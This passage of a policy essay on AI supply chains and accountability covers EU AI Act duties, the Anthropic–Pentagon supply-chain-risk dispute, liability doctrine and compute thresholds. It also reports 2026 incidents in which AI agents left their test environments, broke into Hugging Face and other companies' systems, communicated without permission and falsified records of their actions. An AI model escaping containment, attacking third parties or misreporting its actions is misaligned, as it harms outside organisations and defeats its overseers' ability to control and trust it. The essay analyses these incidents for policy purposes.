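Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of this rule because it would have made the employer with the chatbot responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the system, which the employer could neither see nor change. The original developer would have had no duties. The final text partly meets this criticism by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one and give it the information and technical access it needs. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer in much the same position as under the draft.

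Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies parts or services for it. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. D and C can easily sign one. Read literally, the duty also covers A, whose software is part of the finished tool, but D does not know that A exists and so cannot sign an agreement with it. The Act leaves the details to the parties, protects their trade secrets, and allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms.

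Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, since a volunteer who publishes a date-reading program could hardly negotiate with everyone who downloads it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, which leaves their open-source developers in an odd position. If their model poses no systemic risk, the Act excuses them from providing its standard documentation to customers, but they must still make a written agreement with a customer whose system is high-risk.

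That standard documentation is the Act's other main tool for passing information downstream. It must describe the tasks a model is meant for, its size and design, the form of its inputs and outputs, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data where relevant. It goes to companies that build the model into their own systems, one step down the chain. Whether the information travels further depends on what those companies tell their customers.

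### Usage policies, indemnities and component inventories

The documentation must also include the developer's usage policy, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can enforce the policy by refusing requests or closing an account. If someone who has downloaded the weights breaks the policy, the developer can only try to find them and sue for breach of the licence.

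An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the output, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used the product's filters. The promise gives Microsoft a financial reason to reduce the risk and customers a reason to keep the filters on. An indemnity covers only the losses it names, and the amount may be capped. A typical cap is one year's fees, so a customer paying $50,000 a year could recover at most $50,000 on a $5 million claim.

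A component inventory lists the parts of a software product, much like the ingredient records that Sheh and Geappen recommend. Brown cites an analysis which found that TensorFlow, a common toolkit for building AI models, depended on 97 Python modules. Researchers showed that a flaw in one widely used module, numpy, could crash applications built with TensorFlow. A company with a complete inventory could quickly check whether it used the faulty version, instead of having to ask its suppliers and wait.

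Large buyers can insist on such records. In 2023 the US government was limiting its purchases of critical software to products that met federal security standards, including standards on the origin of software components. Brown suggests that other governments may need something similar when they buy AI.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A government can also use its power as a buyer to remove a supplier's conditions. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes such a dispute. In 2025, Anthropic signed its first direct contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. An addendum to the company's usage policy, covering military and intelligence work, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

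When the department wanted to put Anthropic's Claude models on its GenAI.mil platform, it asked for permission to put them to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own. The department replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

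In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it refused, he might use the Defense Production Act against it or designate it a "supply chain risk". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but that it would keep serving the department for up to six months.

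The department sent Anthropic two formal letters, each based on a different statute. Anthropic challenged one in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Preliminary injunction on 26 March; judgment for Anthropic on four of five claims on 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |
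| Does the statute require a bad motive? | Yes | No, although the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Why did the department act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because contract negotiations had failed |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that she relied partly on the department's own internal memorandum, which gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. She also found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and had not given the company a chance to correct the mistake first.

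The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's fears were reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the court: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

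On that reading, a supplier can become a security risk by stating a limit in its contract and building it into the product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same would apply to a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government for not paying its bills. A military buyer has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order during an operation, but it could address that by choosing another supplier, without keeping Anthropic out of other companies' military work.

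The exclusion spreads through flow-down clauses, the same device that could carry A's warning to D. If a government contract includes the FASCSA clauses, contractors and subcontractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly, report that use, and stop it if the department tells them to. If a subcontractor's programmers used a coding assistant that offers models from several developers, including Claude, the subcontractor would need to know whether Claude had written any of the code it delivered. The clauses apply only to work done for the contract, so their scope is narrower than the ban on all business that Hegseth announced. The ruling also does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

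On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

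### Terms written by the strongest party

Critics of governing through contracts object that private terms bind only the parties and favour whichever is stronger. The dispute supports both objections. Anthropic's two restrictions protected people who might come under surveillance or attack, but those people were not parties to the contract and would have had little prospect of enforcing it. Either outcome would have bypassed the legislature, since Anthropic could have given up the protection, or the department could have accepted a company's limits on the military, without a vote in Congress. A prohibition this important belongs in a statute, which would bind the department and every supplier.

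The objection is weaker where the law controls what a contract may say. The EU's standard contract for sending personal data abroad has core terms that companies may not change, and the people described in the data can enforce many of them. The EU's Data Act of 2023 addresses unequal bargaining power. Under the Act, an unfair term about access to data does not bind a company that tried and failed to negotiate it. A legislature could extend this approach from data to models, for example by voiding any term that forbids a customer to test a model for bias.

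Courts can also look past what a contract says. European data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor" that follows the controller's instructions. AI providers often describe themselves in their terms as processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own models. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to the facts than to such labels. Someone still has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate, and most small customers will do neither.

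Even a well-written contract term achieves little if nobody checks whether suppliers comply. In one of Brown's examples, technology companies had codes of conduct for their mineral suppliers. In 2021 Brazilian federal police found that companies had been taking gold illegally from the land of the Kayapó, an indigenous people, since 2015, and some of it may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles. Apple said it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009, which shows that a buyer can enforce its terms, but only after it learns of a breach. By then, Brazilian agencies were studying electronic tax receipts that would track each gold sale, so they would not have to rely on suppliers' promises.

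## Accountability: who answers when several organisations contribute to a harm

A company that breaks a contract is usually liable only to the other party. Many people harmed by AI systems have no contract with any of the firms involved, such as a patient whose hospital bought a faulty tool, or a business owner whose computers were hacked by someone else's AI agent.

People disagree about who should answer to an injured person when several organisations contributed to the harm. One view is that the law should name a single party that always answers, whatever its suppliers did. The injured person then knows whom to approach, and the named party has good reason to choose its suppliers carefully. The other view is that each organisation should answer for its own contribution, so that a developer pays for a defect it concealed and a hospital pays for a warning it ignored. This is fairer to the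 organisations, but someone has to work out their shares, and most of the evidence is in their own files.

### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, which scholars call the problem of many hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem arises in AI supply chains. The seller of a finished product can blame the provider that changed the underlying model, and the provider can blame how the seller built the model into the product. The injured person goes from one support desk to the next in what the paper calls a "nobody's fault" environment. Few firms keep records good enough to locate the failure or identify who can correct it.

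Better records would not always settle who is responsible. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a failure can come from the interaction of several firms' choices, each reasonable on its own. An investigator might then know exactly what happened and still find nobody who behaved badly enough to be blamed for the whole failure.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

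Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, has long placed liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively.

Suppose a security test has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 million of damage to an outside company, which is an expected loss of $20,000 per test. The contractor that runs the test could remove the danger by spending $500 to check its settings. The developer could remove it with a $5,000 inspection, and the outside company could do so with $100,000 of better defences. If the contractor is liable, it will spend $500 to avoid an expected bill of $20,000, and the other two do not need to spend anything.

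People rarely agree on what real precautions cost. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend the principle as a starting point, but their example shows how easily people can disagree about it. If a user relies on false medical advice from an AI system, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform that carried the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and that the law might focus on end users when the misuse is deliberate.

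A party that could have prevented a harm cheaply may still be unable to pay for it. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can claim the whole sum from any of those responsible, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court attributes 70 per cent of a $2 million loss to a contractor and 30 per cent to a developer, and the contractor has only $200,000:

| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
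|---|---|---|
| Contractor pays | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer pays | $600,000 | $1.8 million |
| Injured company receives | $800,000 | $2 million |

Joint and several liability makes the developer pay three times its share, but also gives it a reason to check the contractor's insurance before the test. Curl and Rozenshtein think this rule may suit harms that do not depend on context, such as generating child sexual abuse material. Breaking into a computer is a less obvious candidate, because security firms do it lawfully when the owner hires them.

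### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

Money is only one of the things an injured person may want. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm:

- Recourse stops the harm, through action by either the responsible party or the injured one.
- Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the injured party to its earlier position.
- Reparation compensates for the harm.
- Prevention reduces the harm before it occurs.

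Someone must first recognise that a harm has happened. A response then depends on consensus (the necessary parties agree to it or have no choice) and achievability (it is physically, technically and legally possible).

They apply this scheme to an imagined hospital that uses a patient-records platform, a tool that transcribes doctors' speech, and a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that improves its tool overall but makes it worse at transcribing some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records and cause the sepsis model to underestimate some patients' risk, so doctors respond too slowly. Several hospitals then drop the sepsis model, although its maker did nothing wrong and may never have heard of the transcription company.

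What the hospital and its patients can obtain depends on who owns the parts:

| | One firm owns the whole chain | One firm owns both models; the records platform is independent | Separate firms compete at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Hard, because the hospital cannot drop one part and switching is expensive | May mean giving up both models | Easy to switch sepsis models, but a new one may rely on the same faulty transcripts |
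| Repair | Technically easier, but on the firm's own timetable | The platform can spot harmful changes and negotiate | Hard if the firms do not know of one another |
| Reparation | Unlikely, since the firm can blame the hospital | Little incentive to offer it | Refunds are likely; lawsuits are workable if the hospital can trace the fault |
| Prevention | The firm can act alone, but outsiders cannot check | The platform can monitor, if the others cooperate | Firms have good reason to adopt shared standards |

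These outcomes come from reasoning about an invented case, not from records of real claims, but they cast doubt on the idea that naming a single accountable firm is enough. The firm that owns the whole chain is easy to find and can fix the fault, yet the hospital has the least power to make it pay.

### Responsibility for AI agents

AI agents further complicate accountability because a person sets the goal but the agent chooses the steps. Reed and colleagues, of Queen Mary University of London, examined how data protection law, the EU's AI Act, and British rules on online platforms and financial services deal with this. Most of the duties fall on the organisation that uses the AI.

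A bank that uses an AI agent to advise customers may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential or because the supplier did not know either. Some risks appear only when the bank combines several suppliers' components. The bank is liable for risks that it can neither understand nor control, while the firms that created them may have no obligations to the regulator. Reed and colleagues call this "accountability fragmentation".

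Regulators have refused to let organisations blame their software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its results.

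Reed and colleagues would combine the two views of responsibility. The user would remain primarily answerable, but each supplier would also answer according to what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. British financial regulation already has two ways to reach suppliers. Financial firms must ensure that outsourcing companies disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. This has led suppliers to offer terms written for the financial sector. The Treasury can also bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to receive this status by the end of 2026.

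Microsoft funded the research, though the paper's conclusions would put large AI suppliers under more supervision. The paper analyses the law and does not measure how often responsibility fragments in practice. It also identifies an incentive for firms to monitor their agents less, because careful monitoring leaves a record that a regulator can use against them, while a firm that hardly monitors can more plausibly claim ignorance.

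### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left their test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the models had also entered accounts on four other services, though it had found no evidence of wider effects on those services.

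METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment on 26 August. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, and they found that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR said it took no payment.

The assessment did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, although much of the argument about blame depends on that. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation. METR noted that agents had been communicating without permission since May.

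Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Solender and Curi (2026) first reported the letter in *Scoop* the next day. Hawley alleged that OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, which he called "reckless". He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the assessors could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October.

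Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards. Separately, Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

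### The tests run with Irregular

In the other cases, a contractor ran the test environment. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) identifies Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, as the operator of the environments behind disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google later became the fourth developer involved. In each case, the developer's model entered at least one real organisation's systems during an Irregular test.

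| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini model enters three companies' systems |
| Late July | Irregular informs the developers; OpenAI hears on 29 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| By the end of August | Meta discloses that one of its models breached a company |
| 18 September | Irregular confirms that Google's cases belong to the same issue, after Google has acknowledged them to the *Wall Street Journal* |

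The statements agree on much of the cause. OpenAI said that a misconfiguration gave its models access to the public internet, although the models had been told they had none. The fictional target in one test also happened to share its name with a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the choice of name to "human oversight". OpenAI also cited a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

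Google was the last to speak publicly. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused the companies no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google said it had notified the three companies but did not name them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google had also notified authorities.

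Irregular maintains that Google's cases were not "a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). Constantin similarly concludes that one faulty environment is mainly a failure to manage a supplier, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what models can do. But Woodward, quoted in the cybersecurity publication The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

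Both descriptions are useful, for different purposes. Treating the cases together makes sense for prevention, because one contractor had one environment to fix. But each company whose systems a model entered would have its own losses to claim, whatever happened to the others. The models' conduct after they reached real systems also needs separate study. Google says Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases, which is a reason to compare its conduct with that of the other models.

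### Each unit applied to the break-ins

The comparison that follows is analysis, not legal findings. The senators' letters contain allegations, and the companies' statements are their own accounts. The legal duties that Irregular and its clients owed each other depend on contract terms that are normally private.

A rule triggered by a model's release would have missed most of the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal model was involved in 95 per cent of it. California would not have required a release report, and the EU's rules on models would probably not have applied. A trigger based on training compute would cover unreleased models, but lawmakers would also need to write a duty about how developers test them. In the Irregular cases, a rule about models would have made four developers answer separately for a fault in one contractor's environment, while the contractor would have had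 no duty because it supplied no model.

The firm is the best unit for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and ran it, so it makes no difference whether the model was on sale. California's law already works largely this way, but it is debatable whether the case meets the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified records of agents' actions, and described this as small-scale. The state might argue that the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes. OpenAI could reply that such limited deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

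The state laws on frontier developers would not cover a company that only tests other firms' models. A legislature could add testing companies to the law, or make each developer answer for its contractor's test as if the developer had run it. Under the second rule, all four developers would have had a strong reason to inspect Irregular's environment before using it.

Contracts are the most natural unit for the Irregular cases, because the fault arose in work that one firm did for another. Irregular would ordinarily have a duty to its clients to isolate the environment as agreed, check that the target it invented did not actually exist, and warn them promptly when something went wrong. Gemini's break-ins happened in May and Google heard about them in late July, but whether that was prompt depends on when Irregular found out.

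The developers also had a duty to give Irregular clear instructions about internet access and to watch what their own models did. Anthropic says it found its three incidents by reviewing transcripts of its tests, so a developer did not have to depend entirely on the contractor's warning. Irregular could have prevented the break-ins with the least effort, since one check of its settings would have protected all its clients' tests. A developer that already had the transcripts may have been better placed to notice that something had happened.

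A contract rule could also have shortened the seven weeks between the first announcement and the last. Irregular knew about all four clients, but each client might have known only about itself, since its accountability horizon need not include Irregular's other customers. If the law had required Irregular to inform an authority when it informed its clients, that authority could have seen the common cause in July.

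The cloud provider would have known much less. 1,200 agents attacking a website would look much like 1,200 agents taking a test on its bills. Records of outgoing traffic might have shown connections to Hugging Face, but developers download models from there every day. The provider could have preserved its records and suspended the account after a complaint. It would be harsh to hold the provider accountable for an attack it could have recognised only by inspecting its customer's work.

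Rules about training data would have done little in either kind of case. If they also covered test material, they could have required Irregular to check its fictional company's name against the names of real companies. Under labour rules, OpenAI's staff might have given evidence, as they may know when their managers first heard about the agents' behaviour. However, California's whistleblower clause would not protect Irregular's staff.

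Government bodies also run tests, as well as developers and private contractors. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model acted against real software developers in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access. The institute said it found no resulting harm, according to EDRM. If there had been harm, a rule that covered only companies would not have applied to the institute.

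### Remedies for an injured outsider

A company whose systems an agent has entered can usually sue for negligence without having a contract. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused its loss. The choice of unit can make this easier or add another way to get help:

| Unit | What an injured outsider might gain | What would still be missing |
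|---|---|---|
| Compute | Records that help to identify the attacker; suspension of its account | Compensation, since the cloud provider is rarely at fault |
| Models | A regulator's order to correct or withdraw the model | Compensation, since fines go to public authorities; any remedy at all if the model is outside the rule |
| Firms | A known company that must answer, probably with money to pay | Proof of fault, unless the law makes the developer liable without it |
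| Data | Compensation for people whose personal data someone misused | Payment for a company's own lost business |
| Labour | Evidence from employees | Any payment or repair |
| Contracts | Payment, if the contract or the law gives outsiders a right to it | Any claim under an ordinary contract, which benefits only the parties |

If an AI agent reaches personal data, the people affected can claim compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for any unlawful use of it, and each organisation responsible for the same damage is liable for all of it. A customer whose records an agent had copied could therefore claim the full amount from one responsible firm, which could then recover the other firms' shares from them. The company that held the records would need another legal basis for its own claim.

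Curl and Rozenshtein stress that an outsider also needs a defendant it can identify and bring before a court. That favours making the developer answer first. An American company could sue OpenAI or Google at home, but it might be unclear whether an American court could hear a claim against Irregular. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, so it could pay for a modest loss but perhaps not a very large one. A victim that could not tell whose agent had attacked it would have nobody to sue, which is one argument for registering agents.

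Proving negligence may become easier. Reed and colleagues note that a person's responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions that person took. In May 2026 a developer might have argued that it could not have expected a model in a security test to enter a third party's computers. After that summer's disclosures, a developer that left such a test connected to the internet would struggle to argue this.

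The public statements about the Irregular cases describe only some of the four responses to harm. Google says that its model stopped and that it informed the companies, and Irregular says it has corrected the known faults on its side. These steps cover recourse and prevention, with notice to the victims. They do not compensate a company for the staff time it spent finding out what the model had seen. Google may not have counted that time when it concluded that there was no harm.

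In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A report made only to a regulator would not help a victim that does not know about the break-in. Lawmakers could require the first firm that learns of a break-in, whether developer or contractor, to tell the affected company within a few days. That company could then secure its systems and preserve its own evidence before anyone settles who was to blame.

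## Monitoring: what can be measured, and whether it tracks risk

A company can report a break-in only after it has happened. To find a dangerous model earlier, a regulator needs something to watch while the developer is still training or testing it. Each unit of governance offers different figures, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Unit | Figure | Who holds it | Can an outsider check it? |
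|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Number and type of chips; megawatts | Chip sellers, data-centre owners, power companies | Partly, from satellite images, permits and sales records |
| Training FLOP | Operations used in training | The developer and any cloud provider it rents from | Usually only by estimate |
| Spending and revenue | Dollars a year | The firm and its accountants | Often for a listed company's totals, rarely for the share spent on frontier AI |
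| Dataset summaries | Sources and rough amounts of data | The developer | Hardly, without access to the files |
| Working conditions | Pay, hours, exposure to disturbing material | The contractor and its workers | Yes, by interviewing workers, if the contractor's name is public |
| Contracts | Duties, limits and prices | The parties | Rarely, unless a lawsuit brings the contract out |

A figure can be easy to check but a poor guide to risk. A power company knows how much electricity a data centre draws, but not whether the chips inside are being used to write malware or recommend films. Labour differs from the other units because low pay and trauma are harms in themselves, so an inspector can record them directly instead of using a proxy. A contract shows what a firm promised, which may differ from what it did.

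### What outsiders know about compute

Power figures are the best evidence outsiders have of a laboratory's total computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its capacity over time. It reported having about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 1.3 million to 2.2 million.

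The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. The two ranges overlap so much that either laboratory could have had more. Ownership records would not show which did, because a developer may use compute it does not own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates compute used from compute owned, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

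Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half. A regulator that watched only those five would probably miss most of the world's AI chips.

Individual training runs are harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. It also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

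Epoch AI estimates missing compute figures with the calculations described earlier, from a developer's chips or from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, it compares the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) with those of models whose compute it knows. Using these benchmark-based estimates to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular, because they are derived from the scores.

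Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. A developer that publishes nothing may have done a larger one.

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, however. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* tracks the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks. That score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026. Lawmakers adopted training compute partly because it was easier to measure than capability, but capability may now be easier to measure for closed models already on sale. Compute can still provide a signal before there is a finished model to test.

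### Training compute as a guide to capability

For several years, training compute predicted capability well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" that researchers found for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. As developers added compute and data, prediction error fell at a predictable rate, so a company could roughly forecast a model's performance before paying to train it. Regulators could make similar forecasts for the few companies that could afford the largest training runs.

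Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the relationship. Models have often taken different tests, so the researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent on it. They then related capability to training compute:

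C = k × ln(F) + b

*F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. With the average *k* of 0.168, ten times as much compute raises *C* by about 0.39. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a tenfold increase in compute covers a little over a third of the gap.

A regulator cannot estimate capability from compute alone, because *b* changes over time. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year, which has the same effect on capability as a sixfold increase in compute. Two models trained two years apart with the same number of operations can therefore have very different abilities.

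GPT-5 also broke an older pattern. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-4.5 scores only 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, despite probably using more compute.

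Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stage in which a developer can train a model to reason through a problem before answering. For example, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Because these figures are illustrative and the exact compute of both models is uncertain, the comparison does not establish whether GPT-5 fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

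Epoch AI did not expect the reduction to last. In its example, post-training compute starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute. If it grew tenfold every four months, in line with one estimate, it would match pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth would push up the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

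*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because inference compute and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have become more important. Ansari cites Hooker's stronger claim that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so a model trained with more compute is not necessarily riskier.

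Training compute is still useful for comparing models built with similar methods at about the same time, but it is a poor way to compare a model from 2026 with one from 2023, or a reasoning model with one that answers immediately.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

As methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If that amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, it drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP after 1 ÷ log₁₀(*r*) years.

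Estimates of *r* vary widely. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is 6. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, reports 16 or 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the same data. It also cites an earlier paper by Ho and other co-authors that found 3 for pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

| Fall in compute needed | Source | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ | Compute needed after two years |
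|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | Ho and other co-authors, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 times a year | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 times a year | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 times a year | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

Within two years, the requirement falls below the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at every rate except the slowest. At the fastest rate, it also falls below the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

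Progress was slower in the 2010s, at least in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. At that rate, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.4 years.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ in what they measure. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Later developers can learn from the first model's outputs, so catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs to know when a smaller developer could reproduce it by any method, including distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, which makes it less useful for this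 purpose.

Ho and colleagues also had little data, and could estimate *k* from only 12 models in three of Meta's LLaMA families. The second family implies that compute requirements fall fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The researchers distrusted the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI sorted models into bands of capability and measured how fast the lowest compute in each band fell. The results ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and an average of about 60 using weights the author chose. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. When the author removed two models that the critic considered unusually inefficient, the weighted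 average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

Inference compute also complicates the comparison. With the same training compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on the index MIRI used. MIRI took each model's best score, so recent models may seem to need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute at inference.

The critic agreed that a threefold fall was too low an estimate for catch-up. MIRI's author then predicted that a developer a year later would need about 20 times less compute to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic predicted about 13 times less, so they disagreed far less about the rate than about the method.

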